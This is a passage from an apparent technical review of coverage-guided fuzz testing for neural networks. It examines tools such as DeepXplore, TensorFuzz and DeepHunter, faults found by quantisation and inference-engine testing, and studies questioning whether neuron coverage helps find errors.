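All 2,000 seeds made the Android detectors disagree, but a disagreement can come from either a malicious app that one detector missed or a harmless app that one wrongly flagged. Only 5,560 of the 129,013 apps in the Drebin collection, which supplied the apps for the test, are malicious, so a detector that called every app benign would be right 95.7% of the time. The three detectors were right 92.7% to 98.6% of the time. Because so few of the apps are malicious, accuracy is a poor measure of how much malware a detector misses, and altered malicious apps make a more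 useful test.

### Numerical failures

Odena and Goodfellow tested whether TensorFuzz could find a fault they had planted. They trained a digit classifier whose cross-entropy loss, the formula that measures error during training, lacked the usual protection against extreme values. After 35,000 training steps, the classifier had a validation accuracy of 98%, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error. TensorFuzz found a non-finite value (infinity or not-a-number) in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 attempts each.

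With no success in a million attempts, the chance of success per attempt was probably below about three in a million. This is strong evidence against random search as Odena and Goodfellow ran it. It is weaker evidence for coverage, because a search that kept adding noise to the same image without using coverage might also reach extreme values. Their paper does not make clear whether the random search could build on its earlier changes.

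The experiment also cannot show how common such faults are in real networks. This fault was in the loss, which a classifier normally stops computing after training. The same mistake in computing the output probabilities would be more serious for users.

### Disagreements after quantisation

Engineers quantise a network to make it small or fast enough for a phone, and they hope its predictions stay the same. Odena and Goodfellow trained another digit classifier with 32-bit numbers and then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same label to all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then added noise to test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found altered versions that the two networks labelled differently for about 70% of the images it tried. Random search found no new disagreements with the same number of mutations.

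Odena and Goodfellow limited the noise because they wanted images with a clear right answer, but the limit still allows large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which in the worst case leaves a fifth of the contrast.

Rounding to 16 bits introduces only small errors, so it usually changes a label only when the two highest scores are almost equal. Suppose the 32-bit classifier gives an image a score of 4.999 for "4" and 5.000 for "9". Between 4 and 8, 16-bit numbers are 1/256 apart, so both scores round to 5.000. If the program breaks ties by choosing the lower digit, the label changes from 9 to 4.

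If the picture shows a 4, the quantised network is right. This kind of disagreement occurs on an image where the original network was already uncertain, so it exposes a weakness in that network as much as damage from quantisation. Quantisation did little damage on ordinary digits. The two networks agreed on all 10,000 images, which suggests a true disagreement rate below about 3 in 10,000.

Xie and colleagues looked for quantisation faults in seven networks. They converted 1%, 50% or all of each network's weights from 32 to 16 bits and reran the tests that DeepHunter had generated. None of the original seeds had caused a disagreement between the original and converted networks. The table gives the range in the number of disagreements across the six coverage criteria.

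| Network | 1% of weights | 50% of weights | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 9–63 | 43–141 | 36–164 |
| LeNet-4 | 9–39 | 31–84 | 25–85 |
| LeNet-5 | 2–16 | 22–91 | 23–100 |
| ResNet-20 | 0–15 | 0–62 | 0–71 |
| VGG-16 | 1–11 | 3–48 | 5–52 |
| MobileNet | 33–89 | 400–1,198 | 435–1,113 |
| ResNet-50 | 6–22 | 11,805–58,796 | 11,793–58,747 |

Converting all the weights sometimes caused slightly fewer disagreements than converting half of them. Xie and colleagues suggest that rounding errors can cancel out. Most of these differences are small enough to be chance, though, since the figures for 1% and 50% are averages over five random choices of weights.

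ResNet-50 stands out far more. Its disagreements rose from at most 22 to at least 11,805 between 1% and 50%, then hardly changed. Gradual rounding error is unlikely to produce such a jump, but a few weights that the conversion corrupts could. In that case, tens of thousands of failing images would have one cause. Xie and colleagues did not investigate this.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) compared TensorFuzz with DeepEvolution, their tool for searching over image transformations. DeepEvolution represents brightness, contrast, rotation angle and other settings as a list of numbers. It improves ten such lists over ten rounds, favouring settings that activate new neurons. They tried seven search algorithms, most of them modelled on animal behaviour, and gave TensorFuzz the same number of test cases per image.

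Starting from 50 digits, TensorFuzz found 8 inputs on which the 32-bit and 16-bit networks disagreed, while DeepEvolution's seven search algorithms found between 24 and 71. With 100 digits, TensorFuzz found 17 and the others found between 66 and 136. The comparison does not show that the search algorithms caused the difference, because TensorFuzz could only add noise, while DeepEvolution could also rotate, scale and blur the digits, and Ben Braiek and Khomh did not run a random search with the same transformations.

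TensorFuzz also did much worse here than in its own paper. Its eight inputs came from at most eight of the 50 images, or 16%, compared with about 70% in Odena and Goodfellow's experiment. A different network and fewer mutations could both have contributed.

### Unwanted text

Odena and Goodfellow's last experiment used a small language model that continues a user's opening text one character at a time. The model was a two-layer LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each character to the next. They trained it on a collection of Shakespeare's writing.

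TensorFuzz altered the opening text and used the model's hidden state at the end of that text as the coverage signal. It looked for output that repeated the same word many times in a row or contained any of ten forbidden words. The model picks each character partly at random, so Odena and Goodfellow used the same random seed every time. The same opening text then always led to the same continuation, and they could reproduce any failure.

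After 24 hours, TensorFuzz had made the model produce six of the ten forbidden words, and random search had made it produce one. Both methods also made the model repeat words. The researchers ran each method only once, so luck may explain some of the gap. They also fixed the random numbers, which limits the result, because an opening that leads to a forbidden word with one set of random numbers may be harmless with another.

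### Which of these are bugs?

The planted numerical failure is a bug in the ordinary sense. It is in a known formula, and a programmer can fix it by subtracting the largest score from all the scores before raising e to the power of each. The largest term is then e⁰ = 1, so this one edit prevents the overflow for every input that caused it.

The steering error is in the weights that training produced, not in a particular line of code. The program did its arithmetic as intended, but the result is still a fault because a car should not leave the road when the light fades. Fixing it requires different training data or a different network, and the developer must then check that the new weights have not caused mistakes elsewhere.

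Quantisation errors are harder to classify. An engineer who chooses 16 bits accepts some rounding, so an occasional changed label is not a fault unless it happens too often or on inputs that matter. A weight that becomes useless in the conversion, as may have happened in ResNet-50, would be an engineering mistake. For the language model, whether a word counts as a fault depends on the tester's list. The model was trained to imitate a body of text, so it is working as trained when it produces a word that suits that text.

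Counting faults is harder still. Engineers can group ordinary crashes by where they occur in the code, but wrong labels can't be grouped this way, so researchers usually count failing inputs. Starting from 6,000 images, DeepHunter found between 19,500 and 54,200 errors across seven networks, depending on the coverage criterion. The highest total averages nine errors per starting image. DeepEvolution's most productive algorithm found 3,601 errors from 100 digits, or 36 per digit.

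Grouping failures by what repairs them might be better. If adding night-time photographs to the training data corrected a thousand steering errors, those errors could reasonably count as one fault. None of these studies tried this, so their totals do not show how many separate weaknesses the tools found.

Totals from different studies disagree. In *CAGFuzz*, Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) generated 2,000 altered digits with each of several tools and counted only 34 errors for DeepXplore. Pei and colleagues had reported between 827 and 1,968 disagreements per network from 2,000 digits with the same tool. Different settings or counting rules could account for the gap. DeepHunter had no public version at the time, so Zhang and colleagues used their own copy of its eight image changes, which produced 670 errors.

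### Altered inputs that are no longer valid

A failing input is evidence of a fault only if it still has a clear right answer. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* reports that 42% of the tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic (which computes pairs of inputs for sign-sign coverage) were invalid on average, and all of them were in the worst case.

These figures depend on the score below which the variational autoencoder rejects an image. The researchers chose this cut-off by scoring images from the right dataset and unrelated images, then taking the value that best separated the two groups. A cut-off chosen this way may not separate legible digits from illegible ones.

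Invalid images can also raise a coverage score. On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons and 100 invalid ones covered 35. Together they covered 42, six more than the valid images alone. Another 100 valid images might have reached some of those six, but a tester who judges a suite only by neuron coverage would still have no reason to discard the invalid images. DLFuzz's invalid images added no coverage, since its valid images covered 24 neurons and the two sets together also covered 24.

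In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) tested five generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, on three classification tasks. They compared two automated checks with the judgements of 220 people recruited online. The automated checks accepted 84% of the generated inputs.

That is far more than the 58% implied by the earlier study, but the mix of tools was different. Only two of the five generators edit pixels directly. Two others alter the internal numbers of a network that generates images, and the fifth turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the lines. These last three methods tend to produce images that still look like members of the dataset.

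Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A 4 that has turned into a clear 9 is therefore valid, but if the tester still expects a 4, the network's correct answer of 9 counts as an error. Riccio and Tonella found that the generators did not always preserve the original label, so the share of genuine errors may be well below 84%.

The automated checks matched human judgments 78% of the time. They were less reliable on detailed photographs and on simple images that people could read easily but that looked unlike the rest of the dataset. The 78% is hard to interpret alone, because when most inputs are valid, a check that accepts everything will also match human judgments most of the time.

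Riccio and Tonella also question how much tiny pixel changes matter to ordinary users. Such changes rarely occur unless a camera malfunctions, so they consider these tests more relevant to security, where an attacker chooses the input. The darkened road image is more relevant to ordinary use, since cameras operate in poor light every evening.

### Retraining and the search for bad labels

To improve the digit classifiers, Pei and colleagues added 100 of DeepXplore's images to the 60,000 training images, labelled the new images by a majority vote of the networks, and trained for five more epochs. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 adversarial examples. DeepXplore's images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than the alternatives.

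The same three designs scored 98.3% to 99.0% elsewhere in the paper, which leaves less than two points to gain. A three-point lead is possible only if the networks in this experiment started with lower accuracy or retraining on the other images made them worse. Either way, the result does not show that DeepXplore can add three points to a well-trained classifier.

Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains. Their tool, CAGFuzz, uses a pair of networks to change an image into another style and back, and the slightly imperfect copy becomes the test. The accuracy of VGG-19, a classifier of small photographs, rose from 77.26% to 95.96% after retraining on such copies. But the second figure comes from a test set that included 35% of the generated images, and the other 65% were in the training data. If copies of the same photograph ended up in both sets, the network was partly tested on images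 nearly identical to ones it had trained on.

Xie and colleagues used DeepHunter's tests to compare versions of a network from different stages of training. LeNet-5 scored 98.3% on ordinary test images after 10 epochs and 98.9% after 30. On tests generated with boundary coverage, the same two versions scored 88.4% and 96.9%, so harder tests can reveal differences between networks that ordinary tests barely show. The generated tests can't be used to evaluate the final version, because Xie and colleagues kept only the tests that it passed.

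DeepXplore can also help trace an error back to the training data. Pei and colleagues trained one LeNet-5 on the correctly labelled MNIST images and another on a copy in which they had changed the label on 30% of the 9s to "1". They used DeepXplore to generate images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1. They then searched the training set for the images most similar to the generated ones and marked the matches as mislabelled, which identified 95.6% of the altered examples.

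The experiment shows that a disagreement can contain information about its cause. The method has a serious practical limitation, because it needs a second network trained on clean data, and anyone who has the correct labels for the same images can find the bad labels by comparing the two sets. The search also relied on knowing which two digits to look for. The 95.6% figure is the share of bad labels that the method caught, and it doesn't account for good labels marked by mistake.

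### Faults in the software that runs networks

Some fuzzers test the software that runs a trained network rather than the network itself. An inference engine loads a trained network, converts it to its own format and runs it on a particular device. If the engine crashes on a properly built network, that is clearly a fault, and testers don't have to decide whether an image is valid or what its correct label is.

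In *Graph-based Fuzz Testing for Deep Learning Inference Engines*, Luo, Chai and colleagues (2021) tested MNN, Alibaba's inference engine. Their inputs were whole networks assembled from 50 kinds of operation and three ready-made combinations. The networks needed no training because the engine should run any set of weights correctly.

The fuzzer varied the connections between operations, the size of the input and the settings of each operation. To guide it, Luo and colleagues measured which operations the tests had used, how many inputs and outputs each operation had, which operations fed into which, and which sizes and settings had occurred. Neuron coverage would not work as a guide because every test is a different network.

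Crashes were one oracle. The other was differential testing against Google's TensorFlow. MNN passed if fewer than 0.1% of its output numbers differed from TensorFlow's by more than 0.1%. With about 1,000 generated networks, Luo and colleagues found more than 40 distinct failures, including these:

- MNN's documentation listed an operation called TopKV2 as supported, but almost every network that contained it failed to convert or run.
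- An operation that joins several inputs together lost some of the data when it received more than two.
- Dividing by zero gave infinity in TensorFlow and not-a-number in MNN.
- When a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, received a not-a-number value, TensorFlow passed it on and MNN returned 1.

The sigmoid fault is worrying because it hides another fault. If that sigmoid produced a network's final probability, the result of a broken calculation would look to the user like complete certainty. The tests also found a fault in TensorFlow, a reference program, which froze while building one arrangement of operations.

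Luo and colleagues counted conversion failures as one if they shared an error type, error code and operation, and output mismatches as one if they involved the same structure and operation. Testers of image classifiers could not group failures this way. The table compares random choice of operations with Luo and colleagues' guided search. Each method generated 400 networks, and the figures are averages over ten repetitions.

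| Operations or combinations per network | All failures, random / guided | Distinct failures, random / guided | Hours, random / guided | Distinct failures per hour, random / guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 103 / 84.5 | 12 / 20.1 | 1.6 / 2.7 | 7.5 / 7.4 |
| 10 | 161 / 89.6 | 20.1 / 31.9 | 2.7 / 4.1 | 7.4 / 7.8 |
| 15 | 201 / 120.3 | 21.7 / 31.2 | 3.4 / 4.5 | 6.4 / 6.9 |

A count of all failures would make random search look better, although it found fewer distinct ones in every row. It kept running into the same faults. The guided search gives each operation a score:

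score = v/n + e · √(ln N / n)

Here n is how often the search has tried the operation, v is how many of those tries succeeded, N is how often it has tried the previous operation in the chain, and e is 1/√2. Luo and colleagues call a run a success when the outputs match, so the formula appears to steer the search away from operations that always fail. Suppose N is 40 and the search has tried two operations ten times each. If one succeeded eight times, its score is 0.8 + 0.43 = 1.23. If the other never succeeded, its score is 0.43. TopKV2 was close to this second case, since it hardly ever succeeded.

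The guided search also took longer, and the two methods found almost the same number of distinct failures per hour. Luo and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable. Random search would probably have slowed down if it had run as long, because more and more of its failures would have been repeats. The guided search may therefore still have an advantage at equal time, though it is likely to be smaller than the table's third column suggests.

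## How much coverage guidance helped

The case for coverage guidance depends on three claims: that guidance raises coverage, that test suites with higher coverage expose more faults, and that developers who test for coverage end up with better networks. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, coverage rose during DeepHunter's 24-hour runs, but higher coverage is useful only if it leads to faults that the fuzzer would otherwise have missed. The most direct way to check this is to run the same tool with and without guidance.

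### DeepXplore without its coverage term

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore with and without coverage guidance on handwritten digits. Setting λ₂ to 0 removes coverage from the objective and leaves only the search for disagreements. They ran three experiments with 2,000 random seeds, using λ₂ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, and counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded 0.25.

| Experiment | Neuron coverage, without / with the term | Disagreements, without / with | Average distance from the seed, without / with |
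|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 871 / 776 | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 789 / 680 | 194.6 / 253.2 |
| 3 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 734 / 658 | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The coverage term raised neuron coverage (NC) by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. On a digit classifier with 268 neurons, a gain of 1.2 points is about three neurons. Pei and colleagues argue that small gains matter because coverage gets harder to raise as it increases. They say the number of disagreements fell because the coverage term makes DeepXplore search for different kinds of disagreement instead of collecting many with the same cause.

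That would be a good trade, but the evidence for it is the last column of the table, called diversity. It adds up the absolute pixel changes between each generated image and its seed. Two images can both be far from their seeds and still expose the same weakness. The lighting rule was probably the only constraint in this experiment, as in most of the paper's image tests, so each generated image was a brighter or darker copy of its seed. In that case, a larger distance mostly means a larger change in brightness. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the average change per pixel in the first experiment was 0.30 without the coverage term and 0.36 with it.

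Their explanation also fits poorly with the published algorithm, which stops working on a seed after its first disagreement. Even without the coverage term, DeepXplore could not collect dozens of near-copies from one seed, so a lower total suggests that more seeds produced no disagreement. Disagreements from different seeds may share a cause, but Pei and colleagues did not group them by cause, so we cannot tell from their numbers whether the coverage term reduced the repetition.

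Other such comparisons gave mixed results. Lee and colleagues' search did at least as well when it chose neurons at random as when it chose ones not yet covered. TensorFuzz easily beat random search, though the random search may have been at a disadvantage.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019) suggested a reason to doubt the successes. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's activations, while natural images were very sparse there. A tool that follows gradients towards wrong answers will then find errors in whichever regions it visits, and it will visit new regions because it moves away from natural images. The number of errors found and the coverage can therefore rise together even if coverage guidance contributes nothing.

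### Rewarding coverage in an adversarial attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran the largest test of coverage as a goal. They took two standard methods for making adversarial examples and added a reward for coverage, whose weight they could increase step by step. One method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly follows the gradient towards a larger error while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The other, the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, looks for the smallest change that makes the network wrong. With the added reward, the CW attack minimises:

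a · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + w · Σ over layers l of div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

Here x is the original image and δ is the change to it. L is a loss that is low when the network gives the wrong label, and the constant a sets its weight. ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. The last term, which is new, has weight w and measures how far the activations in each layer are from U, a uniform distribution in which every neuron is equally active.

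The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each activation is expressed as a share of its layer's total, the divergence for a layer of four neurons is 0 when all four are equally active and ln 4, about 1.39, when only one is active. Reducing the divergence activates quiet neurons but also pulls very active ones down towards the average. On one of the driving networks, NC at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16% of its original value.

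Harel-Canada and colleagues applied both attacks to eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car. The networks had between 478 and 563,210 neurons. Each test suite started with 100 images spread evenly over the classes. By varying the attack, its limits, the weight w and the layers it applied to, they produced 2,095 suites with more than 200,000 images in total.

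The reward did raise coverage. At a threshold of 0.2, the unaltered images covered 22.8% of neurons on average, and the altered ones covered about 27%. But the attacks fooled the networks less often as the weight increased:

| Weight on coverage | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

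They then calculated the correlation between a suite's NC and its attack success rate for each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, −1 means one falls as the other rises, and 0 means they are unrelated. Only two correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7). Another 21 were positive but weaker, 33 were negative, and 8 could not be calculated, probably because the attack did equally well on every suite.

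The abstract concludes that higher NC leads to fewer defects detected, but the correlations don't support this. Most were weak, and their averages over the networks lay between −0.08 and 0.09 for both attacks at every threshold above 0. On one photograph classifier, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were moderately positive. A fairer reading is that NC had no consistent relationship with errors in these suites.

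Another, simpler explanation for the falling success rate is that a search with two goals usually does less well on each. Rewarding an irrelevant property, such as how green the image is, might also have reduced the number of errors. The drop from 65% to 35% is therefore good evidence against adding a coverage reward to an attack, but weaker evidence that high-coverage images are poor tests in themselves.

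### Less natural images and lopsided predictions

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether a higher NC made the images less realistic. They used two automatic scores for the photographs and driving scenes. The Inception Score is high when a separate image classifier recognises each picture confidently and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is low when that classifier's internal features for the set of altered images are similar to those for the originals.

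Only one of 64 correlations showed a strong link between higher neuron coverage (NC) and more natural images, while 44 pointed the other way. In one example, a suite with 29% coverage had an FID of 0.10, while another with 33% had an FID of 2.96 and visibly noisier images. The paper's claim that raising NC invariably worsened the FID is too strong, because 8 of the 32 FID correlations in its table point weakly in the opposite direction.

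Raising coverage could also skew a network's predictions toward some classes. Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology, is 1 if the network predicts every class equally often and 0 if it always predicts the same one. NC had a strong positive correlation with evenness in 3 of 64 cases and a negative one in 21.

The likely cause is that some classes activate more neurons than others. In one digit classifier, images of 8s tended to cover the most neurons and images of 6s the fewest. The easiest way to raise coverage is therefore to alter other digits until the network responds to them as if they were 8s. Harel-Canada and colleagues started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised NC by about 40%, after which 45% of the predictions were "8". They report an evenness of 0.26 for this suite, but that cannot be right for ten classes, because the evenness would be 0.30 even if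 all the other predictions were a single digit. The predictions are still clearly biased towards 8, whereas higher coverage is supposed to make them more varied.

Full coverage can also leave combinations of features untested. Suppose one neuron in a driving network responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single photograph with both in it covers both neurons, so full coverage doesn't require a scene with a stop sign and no vehicle. Some real neurons respond to a mixture of cats, foxes and cars, which makes it even less clear what covering a neuron tests.

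To check that the results did not depend on their own method, Harel-Canada and colleagues repeated the analysis with images from DeepXplore and DeepTest. No correlation for DeepXplore supported any of the three hoped-for benefits, and only one for DeepTest did. Many driving scenes from the two tools had turned completely white but were still labeled with their original steering angles, so neither a person nor a program could have given the expected answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making NC the objective when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

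### Coverage and errors at a fixed suite size

Researchers can also check, without running a search, whether test suites with more errors have higher coverage. They have to compare suites of the same size, because almost any extra image can cover something new. Ma and colleagues did not do this in their DeepGauge experiments, where adding adversarial examples doubled the number of tests.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), Junjie Chen, Ming Yan and colleagues found that 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images achieved 58.53% k-multisection coverage on a ResNet-20 classifier. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%. An increase in coverage after adding adversarial examples may therefore be unrelated to the errors they cause.

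The same team extended the work in a revised study, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Ming Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It covered ten combinations of network and dataset, including steering, speech commands and newsgroup posts as well as images. For each combination, they built 500 suites of 800 inputs, varied the share of misclassified inputs at random between 0% and 70%, and calculated rank correlations between coverage and that share.

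In further experiments on the six image classifiers, Ming Yan and colleagues varied the number of classes in a suite while keeping its size and share of errors fixed. They also repeated the test for errors using suites that contained only a tenth of the classes. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations over the six classifiers and four ways of making adversarial examples. The last column is for the first tenth of the classes, and they report consistent results for four other groups of classes.

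| Criterion | With errors, all classes present | With the number of classes | With errors, a tenth of the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 | 0.38 to 0.96 |
| Top-k neuron | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| k-multisection | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| Boundary | −0.34 to 0.80 | −0.94 to 0.81 | −0.60 to 0.87 |
| Surprise, likelihood version | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.99 |

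When a suite contained every class, NC predicted errors poorly and k-multisection coverage was usually misleading. Ming Yan and colleagues found that misclassified inputs tend to push neurons towards the ends of their training ranges, so a suite full of errors covers only a few sections. Sign-sign coverage did no better in a smaller test on one photograph classifier, with a correlation of −0.54.

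NC was much better at tracking how many classes a suite contained. This supports the original argument for it, that different classes activate different neurons. The result has modest practical value, because anyone with labelled tests can count the classes directly, and without labels the network's predictions give a rough count. NC would be more useful if it also measured variety within a class, such as different ways of writing a 7. The experiments did not test this, and Ming Yan and colleagues suggest finer measures of diversity for later work.

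The last column is the best evidence that NC can indicate errors. If every image in a suite shows a 3 and the network mistakes one for an 8, that image is likely to activate neurons that 8s normally use, so coverage rises. If the suite already contains real 8s, those neurons are already covered and the mistake doesn't raise coverage. Ming Yan and colleagues therefore advise testers to fuzz one class at a time when they use NC.

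That advice is sensible, but its benefit is unclear. A tester who starts with correctly classified 3s can see a mistake from the changed label without measuring coverage, so NC is useful only if it helps the fuzzer reach mistakes. Ming Yan and colleagues used 200 seeds on a digit classifier and found more errors when the seeds came from fewer classes. They did not switch the guidance off for comparison, so the choice of seeds could account for the difference.

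Surprise coverage had the most consistent link with errors, and the link did not depend on limiting the classes. But it was very sensitive to the upper limit on surprise. In the 2020 experiments, Junjie Chen and colleagues set the limit at the highest value in the data, which excluded nothing. For the likelihood version on a digit classifier, the correlation with the share of adversarial examples was at least 0.91. When they lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. On two classifiers of large photographs, the correlation was close to zero even with the original limit.

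Not every study confirms the results for surprise. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) measured how coverage correlated with the number of faults that subsets of tests revealed. The distance version of surprise coverage had no significant correlation with faults on any network or dataset tested, although Ming Yan and colleagues report correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 for it on two of their classifiers. The 2021 paper concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

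*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a more positive result. In every network it examined, tests that covered more of the network's "critical pathways" failed more often. These pathways come from a method for locating the neurons responsible for failures, so a link with failures is less surprising than it would be for NC, which treats all neurons alike. The result suggests that which neurons the tests cover may matter more than how many.

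### Does testing for coverage improve the network?

A developer may care more about whether the network improves than about how many errors are found. Pei and colleagues improved their digit classifiers by retraining them on DeepXplore's images, but they did not test retraining on images generated without the coverage term, so the gain could come from the disagreements between networks alone.

Dong and colleagues found a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, meaning how well a network resists adversarial changes (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

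*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Shenao Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) found that a network's quality did not rise steadily with coverage. It also found that gradient-based attacks did better than coverage-driven tools, both at finding errors and at producing images for retraining.

Yang and colleagues repeated and extended this work in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adding a larger network and higher-resolution images. Gradient-based methods again found more errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Images that raised coverage were no better for retraining than images that did not, and the networks did not improve as coverage increased.

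Coverage-driven tools are still useful despite this comparison, because they found different errors from the gradient-based attacks. Retraining on images from those attacks did not repair the errors that the coverage-driven tools had found. Shenao Yan and colleagues thought this might be because coverage-driven tools can make changes that no gradient describes. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting the tools to changes that a gradient can describe, and retraining still did not repair the errors.

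A developer could reasonably use both methods for this reason. But the result does not show that coverage is the cause, because a coverage-driven tool also has its own way of choosing seeds, altering images and deciding when to stop. Running the same tool with its coverage check switched off would show whether it finds the same unrepaired errors without guidance.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from using adversarial examples in place of naturally occurring faults. A good classifier makes too few mistakes on ordinary test images to fill hundreds of suites, so researchers generate more. The method they choose can reverse the result. Ming Yan and colleagues measured the correlation between boundary coverage and errors on AlexNet, a classifier of small photographs. The correlation was −0.34 with CW examples and 0.80 with the fast gradient sign method, which alters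 the image in one large step. Larger changes are more likely to push neurons outside their training ranges, whatever the network's weaknesses are.

The same thing happened with NC on one of the steering networks, where its correlation with errors was 0.65 for photographs altered with blocked patches and −0.76 for photographs altered with different lighting. Someone who tested only one of these changes would draw the opposite conclusion from someone who tested only the other.

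The activation threshold can have just as large an effect. On one digit classifier under the CW attack, Harel-Canada and colleagues found the following correlations between NC and the attack success rate:

| Threshold | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.67 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Of the 64 results, only the two middle values are strongly positive. At a threshold of 0, this network's original images already covered 78.5% of the neurons, so the score had much less room to rise than at 0.2, where they covered 16.8%. That difference alone does not explain why the sign changes.

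Even one team's results can change between versions of a study. For k-multisection coverage on the LeNet-5 digit classifier, Junjie Chen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.14 to 0.58 in 2020 and −0.85 to −0.97 in 2023. The 2020 figures are for the share of adversarial examples in a suite, and the 2023 figures are for the share of misclassified inputs. The two shares differ because some adversarial examples fail to fool the network. The team also switched from its own code for the criterion to code from the criterion's inventors. The published numbers are not enough to tell which change mattered more.

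Weak baselines can make guidance look better than it is. Xie and colleagues, for example, tested DeepHunter without comparing it to an unguided fuzzer. Comparisons between whole tools can also mislead, because the tools differ in more than their coverage criteria. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiments, the rule for selecting seeds made a large difference by itself, so in a simple comparison, an improvement that seems to come from a new criterion may come from a better seed rule.

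Nearly all these studies also count misclassified inputs without separating them by cause, as Ming Yan and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. If coverage guidance found fewer errors but more kinds of weakness, these counts would make it look like a failure. Pei and colleagues claimed that DeepXplore finds more kinds of weakness, and these error counts neither confirm nor rule out that claim.

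Most of the correlations concern coverage as a measure of a finished suite, whereas a fuzzer uses it as feedback during a search. An altered image that activates new neurons without causing an error might still be useful to the fuzzer, like the "H" in the libFuzzer example, if a later change to it does cause one. A correlation across randomly assembled suites cannot detect this benefit.

In a study of Java programs cited by Ming Yan and colleagues, Inozemtseva and Holmes found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and a test suite's ability to expose faults once suite size was fixed. Coverage feedback still helps fuzzers such as AFL, so a weak correlation is not enough to dismiss neural coverage as a guide. But AFL benefits because reaching new code is often a necessary step towards a crash, and nobody has shown that activating a new neuron is a necessary step towards a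 wrong label.

The on-off comparisons are better evidence about guidance, and for NC they are mostly discouraging. DeepXplore found fewer disagreements with its coverage term, and Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often when they included one. Both tests added coverage to a gradient search already directed toward errors, where it could easily interfere. Random mutation has no such direction, so feedback can help it more. Yuan and colleagues' fuzzer, guided by NLC, found nearly twice as many errors as unguided random mutation, although the unguided version had fewer attempts at each image.

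### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled how much coverage guidance helps. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, pointed out that earlier studies assumed testers knew the right answers. They instead evaluated several common criteria with metamorphic relations, as a tester without labels would have to. Some of the criteria usefully measured how comprehensive a test set was, but their scores were not stable enough.

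A full NC score can be a poor guide to how many violations a fuzzer has found. In Zhang and Sui's 2026 experiments, both fuzzers reached full NC on the traffic-sign classifiers, but one found about four times as many violations as the other.

In their 2026 critique of NLC, Kim and colleagues recommended using networks with known faults, which would also allow a better test of guidance. Researchers could run a fuzzer on these networks with and without guidance, using the same number of mutations, and count how many of the known faults it exposed instead of how many images it got the network to mislabel.

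## Coverage criteria applied to Transformer language models

Nearly all the evidence on coverage guidance comes from image classifiers and steering networks. Chatbots run on Transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. These models have far more neurons and read inputs of varying length, so those results may not apply to them. In 2026, Ren and colleagues tested seven coverage criteria on Transformers with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They asked whether coverage reveals errors, reflects two kinds of variety in a test suite, and helps a fuzzer.

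### Neurons in a Transformer

A Transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

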